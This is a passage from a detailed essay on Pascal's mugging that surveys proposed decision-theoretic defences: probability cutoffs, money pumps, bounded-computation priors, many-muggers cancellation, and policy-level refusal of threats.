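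A defender can answer with a world that has the same number of copies and no Matrix Lord, in which ordinary frauds approach one copy in ten billion. If five dollars is worth 1/400 of a life, paying them loses the equivalent of 3^^^3 × 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ lives. This loss outweighs the lives saved in the first world if the second is more than four trillion times as probable, as it will be if describing the Matrix Lord takes more than 42 extra bits. The critics respond with a world of (3^^^3)² copies, in which 3^^^3 genuine Matrix Lords each control the fate of 3^^^3 others. The defender can then remove the Matrix Lords from that world too, and the critics can propose a larger one. Each new world reverses the verdict, so an agent that weighs every copy equally never settles whether to pay.

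## Ignoring tiny probabilities, and agents with limited computation

A leverage penalty makes the mugger's claim less probable. An agent could instead keep its probabilities as they are and ignore the smallest ones. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this for the St Petersburg lottery, which he devised, and several philosophers have revived the idea. Ignoring small probabilities stops Bostrom's mugger, but it lets strangers exploit the agent by exposing it to risks it ignores.

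### How a cutoff works

In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) defines the simplest version of ignoring tiny probabilities. For each act, the agent removes every outcome with a probability below a threshold, t, then divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1. It chooses the act with the highest expected utility under these adjusted probabilities.

If the cutoff t is one in a trillion, Bostrom's Pascal ignores the happy days the mugger promises, because he gave them a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. He therefore keeps his wallet however many days the mugger promises. The cutoff also makes expected utilities converge, because an act can have at most 1/t outcomes with a probability of t or more.

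Buffon put the threshold for ignoring a probability at one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Condorcet preferred one in 144,768. Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should ignore very small probabilities, because expected-utility maximisers can "needlessly end up (with high probability) poor and on death's door". He thinks the threshold is up to each person, and his own is about one in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of a fair coin landing tails fifty times in a row. At that threshold, a St Petersburg ticket is worth about 50.

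According to Kosonen, Smith (2014) makes a weaker claim in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, that ignoring small probabilities is permissible but not required, and that the threshold can vary between situations. If a gamble has finitely many outcomes, the agent may set the threshold below the probability of every outcome. An agent that did so would have no protection against Bostrom's mugger, whose offer has only a few possible outcomes.

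Monton's threshold narrowly protects Pascal. Pascal's probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is about a fifth of the threshold, so the mugger could raise it above the threshold with less than 3 bits of evidence. The size of the promise would then count in full in Pascal's decision.

A cutoff also makes the agent careless about small risks. Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that an agent that excludes unlikely states is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome in those states and a far worse one. Suppose a stranger offers a paperclip maximiser one clip to press a button that has a one-in-two-trillion chance of destroying every clip in the universe. If t is one in a trillion, the AI presses it, and presses it again whenever he offers another clip. After a trillion presses, there is a 39% chance that no clips are left.

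### Splitting and combining risks

The stranger doesn't have to repeat his offer if he can split one large risk into many small ones. A reader commenting on Sotala's *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) imagines an unhealthy diet that adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases. If the risks are independent, the chance of catching at least one disease is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

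An agent with Condorcet's threshold eats badly if it considers each disease on the list separately, because it ignores every one of them, but it eats well if it considers the chance of getting at least one.

The same reader proposes an "Inverse Lottery" to profit from such agents. Ten thousand people take tickets. One of them, chosen at random, must pay the organiser $20,000, and the organiser pays each of the others $1. An agent that ignores anything less likely than one in a thousand treats the ticket as a free dollar. If all the ticket holders reason this way, the organiser makes $10,001. Against people with Monton's threshold, he would need more than 2 quadrillion ticket holders. A low threshold therefore makes this scheme impractical, unless the target is a machine that can accept bets very quickly.

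A mugger can use the same weakness in reverse, by combining small probabilities. Suppose t is 10⁻¹², and the agent gives a probability of 10⁻¹³ to the mugger being an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who will keep his promise, so it ignores him. He then claims only to have some power that can bring about vast happiness. If there are a hundred such powers, each as unlikely as the first, and he could have only one of them, the vaguer claim has a probability of 10⁻¹¹. The agent now pays, although it has learned nothing new about him.

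The agent could avoid this by treating outcomes as the same if it values them equally. Kosonen considers this the most natural way to count outcomes, but it fails when many outcomes differ slightly in value. If each point on a dartboard pays a different prize, every outcome of a throw may have a probability of zero. Kosonen's interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* gives a more practical example. The chance that a pandemic wipes out humanity between 1 pm and 2 pm on a particular day in 2055 is tiny, and so is the chance for the next hour. Each extra second of civilisation could add a little value, so extinction at each of these times may count as a different outcome. The agent would then ignore a large overall risk of extinction.

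Ignoring a tiny chance of changing an outcome causes a similar problem for groups. In an example from the same interview, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and many defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it at a small cost. Together they would probably succeed, but if each operator ignores the tiny chance of making the difference, nobody fires.

Pruss (2022) suggests trimming the unlikely extremes from the results of a whole policy instead of from each choice. A policy of pressing the stranger's button a trillion times has a 39% chance of disaster, so the AI would refuse it. A policy of paying a thousand muggers on Bostrom's terms has only a 10⁻¹³ chance of producing the happy days, still below one in a trillion, so Pascal would keep his wallet. Smith and Monton also evaluate similar choices together in reply to a problem about repeated choices. But this approach requires the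 agent to know how many similar choices it will face, and Kosonen constructs a trap that needs only one round.

### Money pumps

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a money pump as a situation in which an otherwise rational agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. Kosonen shows that different kinds of cutoff for ignoring tiny probabilities lead to different money pumps.

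Suppose the agent ignores unlikely states of the world rather than unlikely outcomes. When it compares two options, it counts numbers on a random draw as one state if they give the same pair of results. It has a threshold of 2%, and ignores anything less likely. A machine draws a number from 1 to 100:

| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
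| Ticket B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Ticket C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When the agent compares tickets A and B, A's 2% chance of $1,000 is large enough to count, so it values A at $20 and prefers it. It prefers B to C because C has only a 1% chance of $1,000, which it ignores. When it compares C with A, the numbers 1 and 2 give different pairs of results, so the agent treats each as a separate 1% chance and ignores both. It then prefers C's $1 to A's $0. A trader who charges ten cents a swap can therefore move the agent from A to C to B and back to A, leaving it with its original ticket and 30 cents less.

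Tail discounting avoids this cycle. The agent orders an act's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a probability of t at each end. Dividing a bad outcome into many slightly different ones no longer makes the agent ignore it, because the agent considers their combined probability. However, Kosonen found that a trader can still exploit the agent.

Suppose the agent ignores 1% at each end and has a ticket that pays $1 with 98% probability. With the remaining 2% probability, the ticket leads to a coin toss, which pays $1 on heads and costs $1,000,000 on tails. The agent values the ticket at $1 because it ignores the 1% chance of the loss.

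1. The trader promises that if the coin toss comes up, he will let the agent cancel it for free.
2. The agent predicts that it would cancel. By then, the loss would have a 50% chance, which it could no longer ignore.
3. The ticket would then pay $1 with a probability of 98% and nothing with a probability of 2%. After ignoring 1% at each end, the agent values this at about 99 cents.
4. The agent therefore pays half a cent now to give up the right to cancel.

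The agent could have kept the same ticket for free by not cancelling later. It would still pay to give up the option to cancel if the loss were a trillion dollars instead of a million.

Kosonen considers several repairs. The agent could commit in advance to refusing the cancellation, which saves half a cent. But if it reached the coin toss, it would have to accept an even chance of losing $1,000,000 when it could walk away without losing anything, which Kosonen finds untenable. An agent that ignores its own future choices avoids this trap, but the trader can exploit it by making his offers in a different order. A rule against paying for what the agent could keep for free still lets the trader overcharge the agent by offering the same gamble at two prices. A rule against overpaying prevents this, but the trader can get around it by adjusting the probabilities slightly so that the two gambles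 are no longer quite the same.

Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, also argues that cutoffs violate continuity, the axiom that fails when heaven has infinite utility. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and a prize is worth 10 million. A one-in-a-million chance of winning is worth 10 to the agent, but a chance smaller by one part in a million is worth nothing. The agent would pay 5 to move from the smaller chance to the larger, which adds only 0.00001 in ordinary expected utility. Kosonen thinks this is less troubling, since the agent gets a slightly better chance for its money. If the agent also shrinks probabilities just above the threshold, it would pay a little less, but a larger prize can offset this.

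*A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (Cibinel, 2023) describes a lottery that is difficult for an agent that ignores small probabilities, because every outcome is unlikely but none seems negligible. The agent needs a precise procedure for deciding which probabilities to ignore. Cibinel argues that any such procedure leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those the cutoff was meant to avoid or to cyclic preferences, which a trader could exploit as with the three tickets.

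None of this shows that an agent should have unbounded utility and no cutoff, since the ticket seller in the St Petersburg case can exploit that agent too. But someone who adopts a cutoff to avoid exploitation has to explain why it is better to lose to the trader than to the mugger.

### Where the threshold could come from

Sotala tries to derive a threshold from the reason for using expected utility. If an agent takes many similar gambles, its average gain will probably be close to the expected value. That reason doesn't apply to a gamble that almost certainly won't pay off in the agent's lifetime.

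Kosonen illustrates the problem with a dialogue in which Satan offers Pascal a series of gambles. Each time Pascal loses, everyone on Earth suffers fifty years of agony. If he wins, an enormous number of happy planets will be created. His chance of winning even once in 20 million tries is one in a googolplex. Accepting every gamble maximises expected utility, but almost certainly leads to a billion years of agony.

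Under Sotala's rule, an agent ignores a probability p if

(number of deals with that probability it can make in its life) × p < 1.

Sotala imagines someone who can make one such deal every second for 60 years, or about 1.9 billion in total. If each has a 10⁻²¹ chance of success, the probability that none ever pays off is 0.999999999998, so the person should ignore these deals.

Sotala admits that requiring one expected success is probably too strict, because people who followed the rule would not wear seat belts. The rule could instead ignore only events expected to happen fewer than, say, 0.001 times in a lifetime, but the post offers no objective way to choose that number. The reader who proposed the Inverse Lottery also objected that, under the rule, someone who lives for 80 years would treat a catastrophe that happens every 79.99 years as their main concern but could ignore one that happens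 every 80.01 years. Another replied that nobody knows exactly how long they will live, so the change would be gradual. A third suggested choosing the threshold that gives the best median result. But the median can stay the same however bad the worst 49% of results become, so this would not protect an agent from the stranger with the button.

The rule also depends on whose lifetime counts. Sotala asks whether it should be one person's or a whole species'. An AI that could consider a billion deals a second would reach 10¹⁶ deals in about four months, after which it could no longer ignore Bostrom's mugger under Sotala's rule. A gang could try to get past the threshold by making the same offer repeatedly. The agent should notice that these offers are not independent. If every mugger tells the same false story, 10¹⁶ payments buy nothing, so the long-run argument is no reason to count the offers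 as separate chances.

An agent could also base a threshold on the chance that its own reasoning is broken. A reader of Sotala's post argues that among roughly ten billion people, at least one is probably living in a complete delusion. Nobody can rule out being that person, so the reader sees little reason to worry about probabilities below one in ten billion.

This argument limits how confident the agent can be, which may help the mugger. If the agent can never be more than 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ sure of anything, it must leave at least a 10⁻¹⁰ chance that he isn't lying. Another reader replied that the real reason to ignore an undetectable delusion is that the agent can't predict which choices would turn out well if it were deluded. This is a better argument, but it doesn't produce a cutoff. If a deluded agent is equally likely to get the good outcome whether it pays or refuses, the possibility of delusion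 adds nothing to D, the difference that paying makes. The agent can then have a reason to act on a D of 10⁻¹⁶, even though the chance that it is deluded is a million times larger.

### Stories the agent has never considered

An ideal Bayesian agent already has a probability for every story a mugger might tell. An agent with limited computation has considered only a few hypotheses and may group the rest under "something I haven't thought of", so it has to choose a probability on the spot when a mugger describes the Seventh Dimension.

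An agent with limited computation can easily choose badly. Suppose the agent never assigns a probability below 10⁻¹⁶ to a story it understands. The mugger could tell it 10¹⁷ mutually exclusive stories, each naming a different number of lives he will save. Their probabilities would add up to at least 10, when they should add up to no more than 1. He only has to tell one of them to get the money, so the agent may never notice the inconsistency.

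Limited computation can also expose an agent to losing bets without a mugger. If the agent has never calculated the trillionth digit of pi, it might sensibly give each possible digit a 10% chance. A stranger who has calculated the digit can offer the agent a bet it is certain to lose. Unlike a Dutch book, this requires the stranger to know something the agent doesn't, and the agent can protect itself by asking why the stranger wants to bet.

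Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* allows an agent with limited computation to revise its prior after seeing evidence, which an ideal Bayesian agent never does. If the mugger tears open the sky, the agent may revise its prior because it would have chosen a different one had it thought things through. It should not make the same revision if the mugger only asks it to imagine the sky tearing open.

For an ideal agent, this distinction makes no sense. Its probability that the mugger is honest given a torn sky is already fixed, so imagining a torn sky should lead it to the same answer as seeing one. A bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit from an agent that breaks this rule. Suppose the agent starts out giving even a mugger who tore open the sky almost no chance of being honest, but would raise that chance to 10% on seeing it happen. If the bookmaker knows this, he can pay the agent almost nothing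 beforehand for a bet that pays $1 if the sky tears and the mugger is honest. If the sky does tear, he sells the bet back for 10 cents. With a side bet on the sky, he profits whether or not it tears. But the profit is tiny, a ten-billionth of a dollar if the agent gives the torn sky a one-in-a-billion chance.

A limited agent has good reasons to accept that loss. A mugger can make it imagine anything without effort, and he will choose whatever makes it pay, but tearing open the sky is much harder. Seeing the sky torn open, unlike imagining it, would also show that the agent's way of predicting the world had failed badly.

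The agent could treat this as ordinary updating. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-million chance to its method of setting priors being badly wrong. The torn sky has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under that method, but 10⁻³ if the method is wrong. Seeing the torn sky would multiply the odds that the method is wrong by a million, making them about even, while only imagining it would not change them.

This makes the distinction coherent, but it also gives the mugger another way to exploit the agent, because the agent doubted its method before it saw any evidence. If the alternative method gives his story a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰, the story has an overall probability of at least 10⁻³⁰⁶, and an agent with unbounded utility should pay for a promise of 10⁴⁰⁰ lives without seeing any evidence. The agent can refuse to act on its doubts until it sees the sky tear open, but that refusal is a policy for dealing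 with people who tell such stories, not a consequence of Bayes's theorem.

### Planning for one's own mistakes

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue to examine whether an agent could protect itself by allowing for errors in its estimates before it meets the mugger. Pascal has lost his wallet to the mugger and is delighted with the deal. His friend Arnauld warns him that a gang is robbing people who maximise unbounded expected utility, and asks him to plan for the next encounter. Pascal agrees to commit to whatever plan has the highest expected utility now.

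In Arnauld's simplest example, half of all muggers look relatively trustworthy, which gives them a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest on Pascal's evidence. The others have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, and guesses at random. Whatever his guess, the average chance that the mugger is honest is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger asks for his estimate and offers enough happy days to make the wallet, worth 1 Util, appear to earn a 50% profit:

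| Pascal's estimate | Happy days offered | Value by his estimate | Value by his advance calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 | 7,500 |

Pascal should plan to refuse muggers who seem trustworthy, because he has probably overestimated them, and to pay those who seem especially dishonest. His low estimate makes dishonest-seeming muggers offer more, and he is more likely to have underestimated them. He admits that this is bizarre. The plan also wouldn't stop him from accepting Bostrom's original offer, because halving its expected return of 100 Utils still leaves 50.

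Pascal objects that if he knows his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and keep his average estimate. He would then accept both offers, since the mugger would base them on that estimate. Arnauld replies that in real life Pascal can judge people to some extent, so he should adjust his estimate somewhat, and might adjust it by the wrong amount.

Arnauld then tries a more realistic model, in which Pascal is equally likely to be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. These errors inflate his expected utilities on average, because the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, well above the middle value. Russell assumes that the true probabilities follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 10⁻¹⁶ with a standard deviation of two powers of ten. Pascal's errors have a standard deviation of three powers of ten.

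According to the dialogue, Pascal should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225, so he would refuse a mugger who offered a hundredfold return but pay one who offered a thousandfold return. The figure of 225 doesn't seem to follow from the assumptions. After an estimate of 10⁻¹², the middle of the range of likely true probabilities is about 10⁻¹⁴·⁸, but the highest values in the range dominate the average. The standard formula for such a distribution puts the average at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹², so allowing for mistakes should lead Pascal to raise his estimate, which makes him easier to exploit. If he estimates 10⁻¹⁶, as he did for Bostrom's mugger, he should multiply it by about 1,500 under the same formula.

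The result depends on how wide the two curves are. If Pascal were confident that every mugger's true probability lay close to 10⁻¹⁶, he should heavily discount an estimate of 10⁻¹². Russell thinks this correction matters in practice for donors choosing between mosquito nets and speculative projects, because nobody is adjusting the payoff to match their estimates. But a mugger can adjust the payoff, and since the correction is always finite, as Arnauld concedes, some promise will still be large enough to persuade Pascal.

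## The mugger's motives and the agent's policy

Arnauld's corrections all concern how likely a mugger is to be honest. But the payment condition, D × V > c, depends on how much more likely the good outcome is if the agent pays than if it refuses, so the mugger's reasons for asking matter too. The agent's reputation for paying may also affect who approaches it. In Russell's dialogue, a gang already seeks out people who maximise unbounded expected utility.

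### What a promise is evidence for

We can split D into two parts. One is the probability that the mugger has the power he claims. The other, m, is the difference payment would make to someone who had that power: the chance that he would deliver after payment, minus the chance that he would deliver after a refusal. Then

D = P(power) × m.

In Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", Pascal assigns a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ to the mugger having the power to deliver the promised 10¹⁸ Utils. If m is the probability that a mugger with that power would keep his promise, paying has an expected value of 1,000 × m Utils. Pascal's wallet is worth 1 Util to him, so he should pay only if m is above 0.001. By his own figures m is 0.1, so he should hand it over.

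The mugger's speech may give Pascal little evidence about either part. A reader of *Alternate approaches to Pascal’s Mugging* doubted that "cheap and familiar statements" significantly change the probability that a mugger will act. A fraud can make the same speech, so it hardly raises the probability that the mugger has the power. The speech raises m only if beings with such powers tend to do what they say.

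Readers of Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* disagreed about how likely the mugger is to keep his word. One pointed out that the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person. If that is true, the honesty of ordinary people is little evidence of his, and if it is false, he has already told an outrageous lie. Another replied that thinking beings in general probably keep their word less reliably than humans do, but still more often than chance.

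The number of lives the mugger names is also poor evidence, because a liar can pick any number and a mugger who really has the power has reason to exaggerate. One reader observed that someone who could kill a great many people with less effort than it takes to earn five dollars would do better to inflate the number tenfold and ask for ten dollars.

A commenter on the forum post *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* added that the mugger's offer draws attention to the unlikely hypothesis that he is honest, but also fits other hypotheses. For example, he might be an evil tempter who punishes people for accepting. If the offer makes both hypotheses more probable, m may stay close to zero.

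### Whether the possibilities cancel

*Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, another forum post, proposes that an agent should ignore an argument for one action if it supports an incompatible action equally well. The argument of Bostrom's mugger fails this test because an unseen "anti-mugger" might reward Pascal for refusing.

One of the post's own examples shows that the test can give the wrong answer, because it compares the good and bad results of acting when it should compare acting with not acting. Cassie, whose hundred specific predictions have all come true, predicts that her country will probably explode. Everyone can prevent this by stamping the correct foot at the same time, but stamping the wrong foot would destroy the country at once, and nobody knows which foot is correct. The post rejects a campaign for the left foot because it is as likely to cause disaster as to prevent it.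 A reader objected that disaster was already likely. If the country has a 20% chance of surviving when nobody stamps and a 50% chance when everyone stamps the left foot, D is 0.3, and they should stamp.

Yudkowsky replies to the cancellation argument that an AI would calculate the probabilities without wanting them to match. He told readers who compared paying with typing QWERTYUIOP that saving lives and destroying them are different scenarios, so there is no reason to expect a calculation to give them exactly equal probabilities. Under a complexity prior, an anti-mugger story that takes one more bit to describe than the mugger's is half as probable. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even a far smaller difference in probability would outweigh the five dollars.

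The remainder might favour refusing. When one reader complained that Yudkowsky had assumed without argument that it favoured paying, Yudkowsky replied, "Let the differential be negative. Same problem." An agent that refuses on these grounds keeps its five dollars, but a tiny difference between two absurd stories still determines what it does, so it would let a city burn if saving the city meant paying the mugger.

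There is also some reason to expect the remainder to favour the mugger. A reader of *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?* noted that some philosophers regard testimony as a basic source of evidence, so someone's assertion is always a slight reason to believe it. An agent that gives this view any credence should think the mugger's claim slightly more likely to be true than that of an anti-mugger it has made up. The post's author replied that he could imagine an anti-mugger whose reward was large enough to make up the difference. Another reader objected that the same method could refute any use of expected value. A donor to an animal charity could imagine a demon who tortures everyone on Earth if the donation goes ahead, and could make the imagined torture as bad as the argument required.

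### The many-muggers proposal

Hiller and Hasan adapt the many-gods objection to finite rewards, where subtraction is at least well defined. Their Pascal first tries to protect himself by giving the mugger a chance of 1 in 10⁶ × (x + 1,000) of being able to deliver x happy days, so that no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. He doesn't know which x the mugger will name, and guesses that each has a probability of 1/2ˣ. The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that 2ˣ other muggers are silently promising the same x days. The factor of 2ˣ cancels the probability of 1/2ˣ, and the expected total becomes infinite. Pascal could lower his probabilities more steeply, but he admits that his only reason would be to keep his wallet.

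The stranger who reminds him that refusing has possible outcomes too then offers him another way out, in three steps:

1. The mugger's story brings one remote possibility into Pascal's calculation and leaves out similar possibilities on the other side.
2. For each remote outcome of paying, Pascal's evidence supports an outcome of refusing that is just as likely and just as good.
3. The two sets therefore have the same total value, so he can remove both and compare what is left, which is having a wallet with not having one.

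Pascal still maximises expected utility and doesn't ignore anything just because it is improbable. Hiller and Hasan apply this to driving, which has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better. Because the two chances don't match, the risk counts. The mugger also objects that he might knock Pascal out at any of countless moments in the next few seconds, though an attack at any particular moment is very improbable. Pascal steps back because distance makes an attack less likely at each moment without making a matching set of attacks more likely. The proposal therefore avoids the problem that probability cutoffs have with risks that an agent can split into small pieces.

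Step 2 is the easiest to resist. The stranger concedes that if the two sets are unequal, "maybe he should take your offer". He argues that they are equal because Pascal has no reason to favour either side, but the lack of such a reason isn't evidence that they are exactly equal. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, a single remote outcome with no counterpart in the other set could decide the matter.

Infinite sets create a further difficulty, because the result can depend on how the outcomes are paired. Suppose paying and refusing each have infinitely many remote outcomes, and each outcome is worth one happy day in expectation. If Pascal pairs them off in order, nothing is left over. If he sets aside the first outcome of paying, then pairs the second with the first outcome of refusing, the third with the second, and so on, paying comes out one day ahead. Hiller and Hasan require paired outcomes to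 match in both probability and value. This can rule out the second pairing, but an agent that calculates its probabilities may not find outcomes that match.

### Outlandish possibilities

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, disregards the mugger's promise without looking for another possibility to cancel it. He thinks it reasonable to refuse a shifty man who offers to save a quadrillion people by magic, but wrong to refuse a warlord who will release medicine if it snows in Los Angeles, even if both offers have the same expected value. On his account, magic is far-fetched because it would overturn our understanding of the world. Snow in Los Angeles, like ten heads in a row, is unlikely but requires no change to that understanding.

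Kaczmarek first suggests that an agent may ignore possibilities that are far enough from its model of the world, then finds that this fails when the agent is unsure which model is right. Suppose a device built in a garage would destroy the world if string theory were true and do nothing if a rival theory were true. An agent that gives both theories equal credence might dismiss the disaster as far-fetched and switch the device on. He therefore restricts the rule to outcomes that occur only in models that the agent scarcely believes and that together receive a tiny share of its credence. The agent is allowed, but not required, to ignore those outcomes.

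This is a probability cutoff applied to theories instead of outcomes, and it has an advantage when a stranger repeats an offer. An agent with an ordinary cutoff can ignore the tiny risk of each press of a dangerous button, press it a trillion times, and run a 39% risk of disaster. If the button is dangerous only in a world where magic works, a trillion presses are hardly riskier than one, because the danger of every press depends on the same fact about the world.

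Kaczmarek does not claim that his rule makes an agent immune to exploitation. The warlord could still dump the medicine in the sea, whatever the weather. But the rule stops the mugger from making up for an implausible story by promising more, because ordinary physics limits what one person can do. That limit may still allow very large promises. A stranger could say, without mentioning magic, that five dollars will secure the settlement of a galaxy, and an agent that takes space settlement seriously would still have to calculate whether to pay.

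### How paying attracts liars

In *Pascal's Muggle Pays* (2017), Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the leverage penalty a crude hack, argues for refusing for a different reason: paying encourages people to make such threats. Muggers carry guns because people hand over money at gunpoint, and they would carry bananas if people gave money to anyone holding one. A reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined a similar case, in which an unarmed man lives off a rumour that his friend is a sniper.

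Mowshowitz draws on functional decision theory, in which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is used. An agent that pays one stranger because of a story is therefore also deciding whether to pay anyone else who might tell the same story.

A simple model shows how this can reverse the verdict. Suppose that over some period one honest mugger approaches the agent and delivers something worth 1,000 only if the agent pays him. Each payment costs 1, and the agent can't tell him from the liars.

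| | Nobody knows that the agent pays | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| Honest muggers | 1 | 1 |
| Liars | 99 | 9,999 |
| Cost of paying them all | 100 | 10,000 |
| Value received | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Net result | +900 | −9,000 |

In general, with h honest muggers and l liars, a policy of paying is worthwhile if

h / (h + l) > c / V.

The left side is the proportion of muggers who are honest, and the right side is the break-even probability. An agent that considers only the mugger in front of it uses the current proportion, 1 in 100, and pays. It should use the proportion that would result from its policy, 1 in 10,000. One of Mowshowitz's readers suggested a compromise in which the agent pays the first few muggers and stops once others hear that it pays.

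Mowshowitz refuses the shabby man in Yudkowsky's story at first, but pays once the sky tears open. He still thinks it more likely that he is dreaming, hypnotised or mad than that he has met a Matrix Lord. But ordinary liars can't fake a torn sky, and anyone who can has easier ways to get five dollars. In the model, if the honest mugger can tear open the sky but only one liar in a million can fake it, the expected number of liars falls from 9,999 to about 0.01. The agent then pays about 1 and receives 1,000.

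The torn sky is much better evidence of the mugger's power than of his honesty. In *Pascal's Muggle*, he says he wants a video of the event for a decision theory conference, which explains why someone so powerful would ask for five dollars. He could be lying about the lives to win a bet with another Matrix Lord. Mowshowitz accepts that he may be lying and pays anyway, since even a very small chance that a googolplex lives depend on the payment is worth five dollars.

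He also refuses to let a mugger gain anything by naming a larger number. If the only reason to believe in 3^^^^3 lives rather than 3^^^3 is that a stranger said so, he would respond to both claims the same way. He would take the size of a number into account if he could check it, and would care much more about saving 20,000 birds than 2,000.

### When the stakes outweigh the liars

The policy argument works against Bostrom's original offer. Suppose the expected number of honest muggers Pascal will meet in his life is 10⁻¹⁶, and each offers 10¹⁸ happy days. A policy of paying then brings him an expected 100 happy days from honest muggers, so he loses overall if it attracts more than 100 liars who each leave him one happy day worse off.

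The mugger can reply by promising more. However many liars Pascal attracts, he can lose only what he has, which might be 30,000 happy days, or about 82 years. At the same probability of 10⁻¹⁶, an offer of 10²¹ days is worth 100,000 days in expectation. An agent that maximises unbounded utility would therefore give its whole life to liars for that chance of paying an honest mugger. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, no ordinary loss from attracting liars would change the agent's decision. One of Mowshowitz's readers added that such an agent would then seek more money by any available means so that it could keep paying.

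Liars could also use up money that the agent needs for an honest mugger. A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested early on that a policy of heeding such threats would interfere with responding to a real one. The expected loss grows with the stake, so a larger promise can't outweigh it. Suppose the agent can afford only one more payment. It gives a mugger who offers only a story a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest, and would give one who tore open the sky a 10⁻⁷ chance. When both offer the same stake, the agent should save its money if its chance of meeting the second mugger is more than one in a billion.

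This supports Mowshowitz's policy of refusing before the sky opens and paying afterwards, but only if money is scarce, since an agent that can afford both payments should make both. The mugger with only a story could also name a stake far larger than the agent expects from anyone else. To resist him, the agent would have to follow Mowshowitz's rule about large numbers. A maximiser of unbounded utility has no reason to follow that rule if it thinks the larger stake is even slightly more likely to be real when someone names it.

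Mowshowitz's main reply is that he can bring in people outside the known universe if the mugger can. His choice is correlated with the choices of everyone who reasons as he does, including the people he might save and the ancestors of the Matrix Lords. He argues that if those ancestors had spent their industrial age mugging each other with stories about Matrix Lords, they would probably never have built the Matrix.

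This can make the losses from paying grow as fast as the stake. Suppose the mugger describes a googolplex people who all reason like the agent. If their policy is to pay, each loses the equivalent of a hundredth of a life in payments to liars. Those losses occur in every world with that many people, whether or not it contains an honest mugger. However large the number, refusing is the better policy if such worlds without an honest mugger are more than 99 times as probable as those where one payment to an honest mugger saves everyone.

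Mowshowitz's reply works only if the people at stake face the same choice as the agent. A mugger can defeat the reply by threatening animals that make no decisions, or paperclips. A leverage penalty that counts only agents has the same gap, for much the same reason. Both rely on the fact that most people can't each control the fate of everyone else.

### Threats and offers

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues that an agent can deal with the threat in Yudkowsky's 2007 story by committing in advance to ignore blackmail and accept only trades that benefit both sides. This commitment doesn't rule out Bostrom's offer, which would be an excellent trade if it were genuine.

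The agent can tell threats from offers by asking what the mugger would have done if he had known the agent had nothing to give. He is making a threat if he would never have put anyone in danger, and an offer if the people would have died anyway and he can save them. A blackmailer has good reason to describe his threat as an offer. The 2013 version of the story is hard to classify because the Matrix Lord offers to save people in simulations he runs himself, and may be the reason they are in danger.

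Refusal can make a threat less likely, because a person who threatens only to get money gains nothing by threatening someone who won't pay. The paperclip maximiser with 10⁵⁸ clips at risk could rely on this only if the chance of a genuine mugger threatening it anyway was below 10⁻⁴³. But that calculation assumed that genuine muggers never do any harm after payment. If 1% of them do, through carelessness or spite, then with stakes that large the AI should refuse if making itself immune would deter more than 99% of the genuine muggers who would otherwise threaten it. Raising the stake doesn't help the mugger, because it increases the expected harm from paying and from refusing in the same proportion.

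Some muggers may not carry out the threat even if the agent refuses. One reader of Yudkowsky's post observed that people seldom kill on a large scale for no payoff once a victim has refused and walked away. Another answered that a mugger is still more likely to kill after a refusal than after payment. That difference keeps m above zero for an agent that decides only when the mugger arrives, so the agent has to deter him before then.

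There is nothing to deter when an offer is honest. An agent that refuses every offer saves the money it would have given to liars but loses everything honest strangers would have provided. It can limit this loss by asking for evidence that honest strangers can supply and liars can't. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* contrasted the mugger with a cryonics company, which can show some scientific basis for its work, other customers who trust it, and at least one life insurer willing to deal with it.

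### Muggers who claim to run simulations

A mugger might say that he is simulating the agent. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga considers a villain, Dr. Evil, who learns that someone has made a duplicate of him. He argues that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original. If the duplicate will be tortured unless it surrenders, Dr. Evil has a reason to surrender.

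Dr. Evil knows that the duplicate exists, but the agent has only the mugger's word. Suppose the agent gives the mugger's claim a probability of 10⁻¹², however many copies he says he has made. If he says one, then by Elga's principle the agent has a 5 × 10⁻¹³ chance of being that copy. If he says a million, the agent's chance of being a copy rises to almost 10⁻¹², which is the upper limit. Naming a larger number can therefore at most double the chance, unless the agent also thinks that worlds with more copies of it are more probable to begin with.

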